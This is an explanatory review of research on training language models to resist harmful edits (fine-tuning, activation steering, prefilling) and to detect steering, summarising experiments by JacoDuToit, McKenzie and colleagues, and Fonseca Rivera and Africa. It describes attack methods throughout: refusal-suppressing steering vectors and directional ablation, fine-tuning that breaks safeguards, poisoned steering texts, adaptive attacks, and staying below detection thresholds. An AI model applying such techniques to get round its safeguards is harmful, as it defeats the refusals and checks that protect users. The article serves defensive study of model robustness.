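# Training language models to resist harmful edits with negative examples, and where the method fails

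## What a harmful edit is and how a negative example works

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Developers train these models in stages, and the later stages usually teach the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Even after this training, a person with a copy of the model can train it further, push its internal calculations in a chosen direction, plant a false fact in it, or write the first words of its answer and let it continue. Each of these is a harmful edit when it makes the model do what its developer trained it not to do.

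One defence is for the developer to make such edits during training, before release, and train the model to give the answers it would have given without them. Each of these training cases is a negative example. The method needs few resources and no new tools, but the developer has to choose the edits before the attacker does.

### How a model runs

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32). Each layer adds something to the list at every position. The running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and adds it to the text. It then repeats the process with the longer text as its input.

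What each layer adds depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Activations last for a single run, while a change to the weights persists. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the target text a low probability. Fine-tuning continues this kind of training on a finished model, usually with far less text.

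Full fine-tuning can move every weight. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights W alone and trains a small addition to them, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, write it:

W′ = W + s·ΔW

Here ΔW is the trained addition, or adapter, and s sets how much of it to apply. In a comparison of methods for changing a fact, *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a LoRA adapter is about 1% of the model's size and needs hundreds of examples, while full fine-tuning needs thousands. Attackers and most researchers who train defences use LoRA because it takes few resources.

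### Where an edit can enter

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as a change to a model's weights or internal representations (activations). It counts an attack as successful only if the model also keeps most of its general ability, since a model that complies with everything but can no longer reason is of little use to an attacker.

Retraining is the most familiar change to the weights, and it can take very little data. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A knowledge edit is much narrower and is meant to change one fact and nothing else. ROME, a widely used editing method, needs a single example and rewrites one matrix in one layer, according to Youssef and colleagues.

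Anyone can make these changes to an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. A thief who obtains a closed model's weights can make them too. Customers of a closed model can sometimes retrain it through a fine-tuning service without having the weights, though OpenAI is phasing out this service. In May 2026, it stopped offering new fine-tuning jobs to first-time customers, and in July it stopped offering them to organizations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

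Activation steering adds a vector (a list of numbers that specifies a direction and a length) to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. This requires control of the software that runs the model, so in practice only the provider can do it, or anyone with an open-weight model on their own machine. The person doing the steering may not know that it is harmful. Users share steering vectors and the texts for computing them, and *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that tampering with those texts can produce a vector that looks harmless but suppresses refusals.

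Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer. It works because the model continues from the text already there, and it does not directly change weights or activations. Companies have offered it as an ordinary feature. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for keeping answers in a fixed format. Anthropic no longer allows it on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and requests that use it return an error. A provider can block prefilling on its own service, but not on an open-weight model running elsewhere.

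These kinds of edit overlap. An attacker can write the effect of a steering edit permanently into the weights, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) demonstrates with the removal of refusal. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports that ordinary input text can also produce some of the effect of a steering edit.

### The steering formula

Let h be the activations at some layer and position in the text. Steering replaces them with

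h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The usual way to find v is to collect two sets of texts, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not, run the model on both, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average of h over texts with the behaviour) − (average of h over texts without it)

Most of what the two sets have in common cancels out, leaving roughly the direction in which they differ. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov et al., 2024), for example, paired each request for bad behaviour with a refusal and a compliant reply, then subtracted the average for the compliant replies from the average for the refusals. Adding the result made the model more cautious. Reversing its sign gives a vector that points towards compliance. An attacker can also delete a direction from the activations instead of adding one, which is called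 directional ablation.

The formula doesn't specify the layers or token positions at which to add the vector. Stickland and colleagues added their vectors at every position in layers 2 to 22 of a 32-layer model, whereas Fonseca Rivera and Africa used one layer, about two-thirds of the way up, and only the last token of the prompt. Vectors also differ in length, so strengths are not comparable between experiments. An α of 1 may overwhelm the model in one experiment and have a barely noticeable effect in another.

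*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that, within a single set-up, too little steering changes nothing and too much degrades the output. JacoDuToit's *full_7b* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows both effects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model answered questions while a vector for another concept steered its activations. At a steering strength (α) of 0.4, it gave the steered answer 12% of the time, and at 1.0 it did so 81% of the time. At 1.6 the rate fell to 66%, because a third of the answers were now neither correct nor what the steering aimed at.

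A steering vector can affect refusal even when it was made to change something else. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness", and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 4% to 42%. They attribute such shifts to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction, the direction in activation space that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers.

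### Training on sampled edits

A negative example has three parts: a request, an edit, and a target, which is the answer the unedited model should give. For a harmful request the target is usually a refusal. For a factual question it is the correct answer. (Papers on steering also use the term "negative sample", as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does, for something else: the texts without the behaviour, from which the vector comes.)

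The basic training objective adds two losses:

minimise over θ: E[ℓ(θ; x, y)] + λ·E[ℓ(θ, e; x, y₀)], with e drawn from D

θ stands for the model's weights and E for an average over training cases. The first term is the loss on clean examples, ordinary requests x with ordinary targets y and no edit. In the second term the developer draws an edit e from a collection D, applies it, and measures how far the edited model is from y₀, the unedited answer. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. For steering, e is a vector with a strength. For prefilling it is the opening of an answer, and for retraining it is a change to θ itself.

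JacoDuToit's page describes a small, simple example, a LoRA adapter trained to reproduce the model's own clean answers to questions even when a steering vector was active at layer 14. About 70% of the training cases included a vector, at a strength of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2.

Stickland and colleagues used a finer target. They trained the steered model to match all of the original model's next-token probabilities, with a new vector for each batch of training cases and a random strength. They wanted to stop a developer's own safety steering from degrading ordinary conversation. At one strength, steering cut the original model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 6.53 to 6.05, while the trained model scored 6.43 under the same steering. The steering still worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. They attribute this to the training prompts,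 which came from a general question-and-answer set and looked nothing like jailbreaks. This matters to defenders because a model can resist a vector on one kind of request but not on another.

Training includes clean examples to rule out bad solutions. If every training case contained the same vector v at the same strength α, the weights could learn to always subtract αv in the next layer. The model would then answer perfectly under attack, but in normal use it would behave as if someone were steering it the opposite way. Similarly, if most negative examples end in a refusal, the model can reach a low loss by refusing everything. Both shortcuts raise the loss on clean examples. Stickland and colleagues left a share of their batches unsteered for this reason. Fonseca Rivera and Africa, who trained models to report steering, also included random vectors of matching length so that the models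 could not simply report every disturbance.

### Searching for the worst edit

The second term of the objective is an average, so a rare failure barely affects it. If one edit in a thousand still defeats the trained model, a test on a hundred random edits will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds that edit can use it every time.

The remedy is to replace the sampled edit with the most damaging one the developer can find:

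minimise over θ: E[ℓ(θ; x, y)] + λ·E[max over e in B of ℓ(θ, e; x, y₀)]

B is a budget, for instance all changes to the activations up to a certain length. Training against the worst edit in B is called adversarial training. The model changes after each step, so the search for the worst edit has to be repeated on the new version. The form comes from research on neural-network classifiers, where *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) described it as a maximisation inside a minimisation. According to that paper, the developer must first state exactly which attacks the model should withstand. The objective doesn't cover edits outside B, and the search inside B is approximate, so it can miss the worst edit.

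Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied this to activations. For each harmful request, they searched for the small change to the activations that made a particular harmful reply most likely, then trained the model to refuse despite that change. They generally changed several layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each layer. To limit side effects, they mixed in ordinary conversations or penalised the model for drifting from its original predictions on them. The search made training use about nine times as much compute as plain refusal training. A rival method that searched for text attacks used more than 6,500 times as much compute as plain refusal training, which helps explain the appeal of working on activations.

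### Held-out and adaptive attacks

Any defence does well on the edits it was trained on, so the important measure is how well it resists new ones. An attack can differ from the training edits in several ways.

The mildest is a new target concept. The training vectors might push towards one set of wrong answers and the test vectors towards another, with everything else the same. A greater strength is a harder test. JacoDuToit's page reports both, as the share of answers that stayed correct before and after training:

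| Steering strength α | Training concepts, before → after | New concepts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% → 100% | 88% → 98% |
| 0.8 | 56% → 99% | 40% → 85% |
| 1.0 | 9% → 96% | 4% → 74% |
| 1.2 | 1% → 82% | 0% → 60% |
| 1.6 | 0% → 33% | 0% → 20% |

Much of the resistance carried over to new concepts. Little of it remained at an edit strength of 1.6, a third above the greatest strength used in training, even for concepts the model had trained on. The adapter did no visible damage to answers given without an edit, although the check covered only 17 questions.

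An attacker can also compute the vector with a method not used in training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this on a model that had learned to report steering by averaged vectors. The model detected 96% of vectors from close variants of the averaging method, but only between 1% and 9% from three methods whose vectors pointed in other directions, although every vector had the same length. The test measured detection, which is a different skill from resistance, but the model had plainly learned to detect a region of directions rather than steering in general.

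Retraining and prefilled answers involve a different kind of access from steering, and a model trained only against steering has not been trained against them. That training can still give some protection. On Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues cut the success rate of prefilling from 49% to 7% by training against changed activations, though plain refusal training alone cut it to 14%.

Any of these can serve as a held-out attack, which the tester leaves out of training but chooses without regard to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the access the attacker is assumed to have. Against a steering defence, the attacker might recompute the vector on the defended model, steer at another layer, increase the steering strength, or retrain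 the model instead. A recomputed vector may succeed where the original fails, because the defence may have changed which vectors the model is vulnerable to.

A good result on new concepts is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an adaptive attacker. New concepts from the same recipe are more samples from roughly the same collection D, so testing on them estimates the average result over D. An adaptive attacker looks for the single best edit in a much larger set, most of which the developer never sampled, and that edit can work even when the average over D is close to perfect.

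Many defences elsewhere in machine learning have failed against attacks designed to defeat them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences against manipulated inputs, even though the original evaluations had tried to tailor their attacks to each defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did the same to twelve defences for language models, most of which had originally reported almost no successful attacks. Those attacks worked through text, so they do not establish how well defences against edits will hold up. But some of the twelve defences had trained on collections of known attacks, which is close to what negative examples do, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set does not generalise. In their reading of earlier work on images, only training that searches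 for new attacks as it proceeds has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it searched for.

Held-out tests are still useful, and Che and colleagues treat them as stand-ins for attacks nobody has thought of yet. Hossain and colleagues take a middle course. They use known attacks but try 40 settings of each one against each model, and report the most harmful result that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. This is adaptive only in a limited sense, because it tunes the attack to the model without studying the defence to work out where it is likely to break.

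## Teaching a model to keep its answer while it is being steered

Two experiments from 2026 tried to make a language model keep its answer under activation steering. They differ mainly in whether steering was active during training. JacoDuToit trained two models with steering vectors active, using each model's own unsteered answers as the target. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, trained a model without steering on written examples of answers that go off topic and then correct themselves. JacoDuToit's models kept many more correct answers, at least up to the strongest steering used in training. The model trained on written corrections tried to recover much more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed.

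### Training with the vector active

JacoDuToit trained the adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in July 2026. About two weeks later, in *full_3b*, JacoDuToit used nearly the same settings to train a smaller adapter for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has less than half as many weights. Both runs used the same concept and question files.

For example, if a training question asks for the capital of France and the steering vector represents London, the target is still Paris, the answer the model gave without steering. The vector was applied at layer 14 of 28 in the 7B model and at layer 18 in the 3B model.

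Like the 7B run, the 3B run used 70% steered cases, at strengths of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and 30% clean examples. Each question appeared six times in both runs, and training went through the data once. JacoDuToit also lists a "relevant" fraction of 60% without defining it. It probably means that the concept was a plausible answer to the question in 60% of steered cases. Another setting required a steering success rate of at least 30% at a strength of 0.8, apparently to make sure the vectors worked on the untrained model.

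Using the model's own answers as targets trains the adapter to resist steering without also teaching it another model's wording and opinions. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies the same idea to text attacks by training a model to answer a prompt that contains a jailbreak, or a cue that invites flattery, as it would answer the prompt without it. The targets must be fresh answers from the model being trained, because an older model's answers would train it to match that older model instead.

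Two years earlier, Stickland and colleagues had trained a model under live steering. They drew the steering strengths from a range that included negative values, so they also trained the model with its vectors reversed. JacoDuToit used only the three positive strengths.

### Results within and beyond the training range

The table shows results before and after training for concepts that were not used in training. An answer counts as steered if it gives what the vector pushed the model towards. The last column covers answers that were neither correct nor steered, such as garbled text.

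| Model and strength | Correct | Steered | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B at 1.0 | 4% → 74% | 81% → 23% | 15% → 3% |
| 7B at 1.2 | 0% → 60% | 79% → 34% | 20% → 6% |
| 7B at 1.6 | 0% → 20% | 66% → 62% | 34% → 18% |
| 3B at 1.0 | 1% → 44% | 81% → 34% | 17% → 22% |
| 3B at 1.2 | 0% → 26% | 74% → 39% | 26% → 34% |
| 3B at 1.6 | 0% → 4% | 52% → 54% | 48% → 42% |

Both models improved a great deal at steering strengths up to 1.2, the highest used in training. At 1.6, a fifth of the trained 7B model's answers were still correct, compared with none of the untrained model's. But the attack success rate, which is the share of answers that were steered, hardly changed in either model. The 7B model's gain in correct answers came with a similar fall in answers that were neither correct nor steered, though these are only totals and individual answers may have changed in other ways. At 1.6, training would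 have done little to stop an attacker who wanted one particular wrong answer, but an attacker who wanted any wrong answer would have succeeded somewhat less often against the 7B model.

The 3B model's resistance was also lower in quality. At 1.0 and 1.2, its steered answers fell by about half, but the share of answers that were neither correct nor steered rose. Some of its apparent resistance was therefore a failure to give any usable answer.

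Both models did better on concepts they had trained on. Even on those, the 3B model answered only 63% correctly at a steering strength of 1.0 and 40% at 1.2, although its training included a strength of 1.2. Its weakness on new concepts therefore can't be only a failure to generalise. More training or a larger adapter might have helped, but JacoDuToit reports only one training setup for each model. Part of the 7B model's gap between training concepts and new ones came from before training, when it already held up somewhat better against the training concepts.

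The difference between the models may not be due to size, because the layer, the vectors and the number of new concepts (40 for the 7B model and 162 for the 3B) also differed.

The 7B model's correct answers on new concepts fall to half at a steering strength of about 0.7 before training and 1.3 after it, based on linear interpolation between the tested strengths. For the 3B model, the figures are about 0.6 and 0.95. After training, an attacker therefore needs roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times the steering strength, but anyone running an open-weight model can increase it by changing one number.

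An attacker would also look for the strength that works best on each model. Both untrained models were easiest to steer at 1.0, where 81% of answers followed the vector. After training, the share of steered answers was still rising at 1.6, the highest strength tested, so the maximum could be higher than the 62% and 54% in the table. A higher strength usually gives the attacker more broken answers, meaning ones that are neither correct nor steered. For the 7B model the increase was small, from 15% for the untrained model at 1.0 to 18% for the trained model at 1.6. For the 3B model the share rose from 17% to 42%.

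Stickland and colleagues, working in a different setting, also found that training helped less as steering got stronger. At a steering strength of 0.5, their training removed more than half of the damage that steering did to conversation scores, but at 0.75 it removed only about a fifth.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) offers a possible reason why steering strength matters so much. It proposes that normal activations sit in separate regions, or basins, and that later layers pull a slightly disturbed activation back into its basin. Steering works when it pushes the activation over the boundary into another basin. On this view, JacoDuToit's training would have moved the boundaries outwards without removing them, which fits the numbers. However, the paper tested its idea on steering for refusal and language, and did not study models trained to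 resist steering.

### How much the test can support

All of these figures come from two model cards by one developer, with one random seed for each model. At each strength, the 680 answers for the 7B model and 2,754 for the 3B come from the same 17 questions, repeated for each new concept. Answers to the same question under different vectors tend to succeed or fail together, so the results are less certain than the number of answers suggests. JacoDuToit's own interval for the 3B model at strength 1.2 runs from 18% to 35%, whereas 2,754 independent trials would give about 24% to 28%.

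Both trained models got all 17 questions right without steering, but their error rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 16%. JacoDuToit reports no test of general ability and does not say whether the 17 questions were also in the training set. The record for the 7B run, the more impressive of the two, does not include the code version used.

As a control, JacoDuToit steered the models towards the correct answer. At a strength of 1.6, the untrained 7B model got all seven of these cases right, whereas it had got none right with vectors for other concepts. This suggests that a vector's content does more harm than the disturbance of adding it. The evidence is weak, because a vector for the right answer can produce that answer even if the model is no longer using the question.

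The most important gap is that JacoDuToit does not report whether the vectors in the final test came from the original model or the trained one. Recomputing them on the trained model is about the simplest adaptive attack. Unless JacoDuToit did this, the results come from a held-out test without an adaptive attack.

Testing with fresh vectors could matter a lot, because an adapter can pass a test with old vectors without making the model any harder to steer. Each layer of a Qwen model rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so a vector's effect depends on its length relative to the activations. If training had doubled the size of the activations at layer 14, the old vector at a strength of 1.0 would have roughly the effect it used to have at 0.5. A fresh vector would work as well as before, because the differences between activations would also have doubled, making the vector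 twice as long. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would produce the kind of shift in strength that JacoDuToit found, and only fresh vectors or a report of the activations' size could rule it out.

Other researchers have taken this precaution. When measuring resistance, Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed separate vectors for each version of their models and matched the vectors' lengths. McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each model they trained.

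JacoDuToit's tests also cover only questions with a correct answer and concept vectors applied at the layer used in training. They include no harmful requests and no attempts to suppress refusal. Resistance to steering on factual questions may not protect refusals, just as the resistance Stickland and colleagues trained did not carry over to jailbreaks.

### Recovery after steering has taken hold

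McKenzie and colleagues studied a later stage, after steering has pulled an answer off course. They gave models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or organise a closet, and steered them towards an unrelated subject at every token of the answer. Most of their steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction that can serve as a steering vector.

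In one case, Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a steering vector pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It started with methods for standing and sitting, stopped to admit a mistake, and then gave a mostly sound explanation. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, from optics. McKenzie and colleagues call this behaviour endogenous steering resistance because the model does it without being trained to.

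To measure it, they had Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku split each answer wherever the model explicitly started again, and score every attempt out of 100. An answer counts as a recovery if its last attempt scores higher than its first, so even a small improvement is enough. The recovery rate is therefore a product:

recovery rate = (share of answers with a restart) × (share of those that improve)

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and about half of those restarts improved the answer, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. Four smaller models from Meta and Google stayed below 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%, so the behaviour did not depend on the sparse autoencoder.

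Steering strength also mattered. McKenzie and colleagues set it separately for each vector so that first attempts averaged a score of about 30. Recoveries were most common at slightly lower strengths. Weaker steering than that left little to correct, and stronger steering reduced the answers to repetition.

Instructing the 70B model to get back on track after going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its recovery rate to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so the extra recoveries came from more frequent attempts.

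### Detecting the mistake and correcting it

McKenzie and colleagues ran a control to test whether the model restarts because it detects the steering in its own activations or only because the text it has written is off topic. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers that Llama-3.3-70B had produced under steering and used them to prefill new answers with the steering off.

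The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening. Under continuous steering, the same model restarted in only 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and no special sense for steering is necessary. (The steered figure is lower than the overall 7.4% because the control needed long off-topic openings, which left out the questions on which the model had corrected itself early.)

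Steering made a larger difference to how often the corrections improved the answer. About 95% did without steering, compared with about 50% with it. The model could notice a bad answer from the text alone, but the steering vector was still active and spoiled many of the replacements.

On-topic text earlier in the answer gives some protection against this. In an experiment on 447 recoveries, steered text with no opening before it scored 8.7 for relevance. Steered text that followed a clean, on-topic opening scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement and leave the cause of the rest open. Part of the rest may be a selection effect, because they count a case as a recovery only if the second attempt was better.

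### Training on written corrections

McKenzie and colleagues then tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B to recover, which it almost never did by itself. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write training answers that begin with a few sentences on the wrong subject, admit the mistake and then answer properly. One example drifts from adding fractions to Roman aqueducts and back. The training loss covered only the part from the admission onwards, so that the model would learn to correct off-topic text without learning to produce it.

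The researchers mixed these examples with normal answers in nine proportions, from 10% to 90%, and trained a LoRA adapter on each mixture. They did not steer the model during training. They then readjusted the steering strengths for each adapter so that first attempts again scored about 30, and tested it on about 1,400 steered answers.

Restarts rose steadily with the share of corrections in the training data. The proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. On their project page, McKenzie and colleagues put the recovery rate at 0.4% before training and 18.3% after it, a very large rise that came entirely from more attempts. (One line on that page credits the model with learning how to succeed as well, but the paper's results and another passage on the same page contradict it.)

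The training answers covered the same 38 questions as the standard test. The model had therefore seen good answers to these questions, some given directly and some after a correction, yet its corrections still succeeded no more often under steering. This makes the flat success rate stronger evidence than it would be on unfamiliar questions. The comparison with the untrained 8B model is less reliable, because that model restarted so rarely that its success rate is based on few cases.

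The prefilling control helps explain the result. Written corrections train a model to notice off-topic text and start again, which the larger model could already do when it was not being steered. The corrections don't give it practice at writing a good answer while a vector distorts its activations, which is where the steered model was failing. McKenzie and colleagues also allow for a simpler explanation, that continuous steering limits the quality of any answer and this kind of training cannot raise that limit. They tried only one model and one training recipe, and they suggest training under active steering next.

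### Would training under steering close the gap?

JacoDuToit's experiment gives a partial answer. JacoDuToit trained models with steering active, and they wrote better answers under steering afterwards. This is evidence against a fixed ceiling, at least for moderate steering strengths and for vectors like those used in training.

It does not show that a model can learn to recover, because JacoDuToit trained models to give the right answer from the first word. If this was ordinary fine-tuning, as the settings suggest, the model always predicted the next token from a correct partial answer and was never trained to recover from a sentence that had already gone wrong. McKenzie and colleagues' measure would miss this kind of resistance, since a model that steering never pulls off topic would have nothing to correct and its recovery rate would be zero.

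The two groups also set steering strength differently. JacoDuToit kept the strengths fixed, so a model that needs stronger steering looks more resistant. McKenzie and colleagues removed that advantage by adjusting the strength until each trained model did equally badly on its first attempt. Under their procedure, JacoDuToit's adapters would probably need a strength well above 1.0 to reach the same starting point, and we don't know how the models would behave from there. A direct test would be to train on the written corrections with the vector active, readjust the strengths, and report both how much the strengths had changed and whether a larger share of restarts succeeded.

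Neither experiment tests resistance to a determined attacker. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features linked to self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B. Switching them off cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not lower it. An attacker with the weights could also switch those features off, or look for steering vectors that leave them inactive. The researchers state on their project page that they have not tested such evasion or steering towards harmful content. They also warn that resistance could block a developer's protective steering.

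Training with the steering vector active is not enough to make a model resist steering unless the training target is also right. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also trained with active vectors, but they trained their models to report that steering was taking place, and the models became easier to steer. Another developer, vachik123, has since released *aware-resistant-v1*, an adapter for the same 7B Qwen model. It is meant to make the model report the steering and keep the correct answer, but vachik123 has published no results for it.

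## Teaching a model to notice steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open-weight models to report when a steering vector was active and to name the concept it stood for. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts left out of training. But noticing steering did not help the models resist it. All five models tested on factual questions became easier to steer towards wrong answers, and one began to comply with harmful requests even without steering.

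Detection could still be useful by itself, because a provider could stop an answer when the model reports steering. It would do little against someone running an open-weight model on their own machine, who can ignore the report. Detection also matters to researchers who use steering in safety tests, since they usually assume the model can't detect it.

### What models notice without training

Some large models can already do this to a limited extent. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's much smaller models started between 0% and 8%.

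Part of the ability may be present but suppressed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injected concepts, and that ablating the refusal direction raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The proposed reason is that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts or internal states.

### The training mix

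Fonseca Rivera and Africa used 500 concepts, from hammers to courage, at strengths from 0.5 to 16. They asked questions such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" and divided the cases as follows:

- In 50%, a concept vector was active and the target answer named the concept.
- In 25%, a concept vector was active but the prompt suggested a different concept.
- In 12.5%, the vector was random noise, as long as a concept vector, and the target answer reported nothing.
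- In 12.5%, there was no vector and the target answer again reported nothing.

The misleading prompts teach the model to rely on its activations rather than on what the text suggests. The clean cases teach it not to say yes just because someone has asked about injected thoughts. The noise cases teach it not to report meaningless disturbances, however large.

Only the noise cases are negative examples. In the concept cases, the correct answer depends on the vector.

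The researchers added an equal number of ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, to preserve the models' general abilities, bringing the total to 13,656 examples. Training a LoRA adapter on them took about four hours per model on one GPU.

### Detection on new concepts

The test used 121 held-out concepts, including abstract nouns, chess notation and words in 13 languages.

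| Model | Detected, before → after | Concept named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% → 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% → 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 29.1% |

No model raised a false alarm on clean inputs. The test had only 125 clean trials, so the true rate could still be around 2%. A separate test of Gemma 2 9B found false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases.

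Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute the spread to differences in architecture that they don't fully understand. However, Llama 3 8B scored 43.3% in their main test and 88% at the same depth in their comparison of layers. They don't explain the difference, so the low score may be partly due to how they trained or tested the model.

Gemma was also fairly robust to misleading text. It named the injected concept in 89% of cases when the prompt claimed that a different concept had been injected. The figure fell to 70% when the surrounding text was about another concept, mostly because the model reported nothing.

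A yes-or-no question about steering is also a weak test because steering can push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B, and the push was just as strong when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report no control of this kind. Their models did name most of the concepts, which a bias towards "yes" can't explain, but a steered model tends to mention the steered concept anyway.

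Hahami and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models which of ten sentences had a vector added to it. Training raised the average accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. This is better evidence that a small model can learn to read its own activations, because a general bias towards "yes" doesn't favour any one sentence.

### Why there is a threshold

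Activations vary from prompt to prompt even without steering, so a small push can get lost in the ordinary variation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa model that variation as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which records how much activations vary in each direction. If h′ is the activation after steering, the best possible test for a known vector v computes

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

and reports steering when s exceeds a cut-off. The calculation subtracts the expected activation, gives less weight to directions that vary a lot anyway, and measures how far the remainder points along v. Steering raises the average of s. The size of that rise, relative to the normal spread of s, is the signal-to-noise ratio:

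SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Doubling the steering strength therefore doubles the ratio. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the model should rarely detect steering while the ratio is well below the cut-off, and its detection rate should rise quickly once the ratio passes the cut-off. Gemma 2 9B detected none of the vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

The theory explains why a threshold exists but not why it is so sharp. Fitted to the results at strengths 1 and 2, the formula predicts a detection rate of about 29% at 0.5 and false alarms on about 10% of clean inputs. Both rates were actually zero. The trained model is evidently less likely to report weak steering than this simple test would be, even though its training included vectors at 0.5.

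An attacker could try to stay below the threshold. It is unclear whether such weak steering would achieve anything, because the resistance tests used strengths of 4 and above.

### Familiar directions, not anomalies

The formula also implies that a detector tuned to one set of directions should miss others. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this on Gemma 2 9B with vectors from eight other methods and with random directions, all scaled to the same length. They used cosine similarity to compare each kind with the training vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

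| How the vector was computed | Cosine similarity to training vectors | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (used in training) | 1.000 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.937 | 96% |
| Difference of k-means cluster centres | 0.913 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.287 | 1% |
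| Independent component analysis (ICA) | 0.287 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.241 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

An anomaly detector would have responded to all of these vectors, including the random ones. The method mattered only through the direction it produced, which is why logistic regression did as well as averaging even though the calculations are quite different. No method fell between 0.29 and 0.70, so the results don't show where in that range detection starts to fail.

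The training mix probably contributed to this, because the noise cases rewarded the model for not reporting unfamiliar vectors. Leaving them out might help the model detect more kinds of vectors but also cause more false alarms. Training the model to report noise may not help much. When Hahami and colleagues trained their smallest model to locate random vectors, it reached only 14.9% on concept vectors.

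Models that haven't been trained to detect steering, by contrast, seem better at detecting an injection than at identifying the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two of the largest open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is. They too used concept vectors, so it is unclear whether such models would detect the PCA vectors that the trained detector misses.

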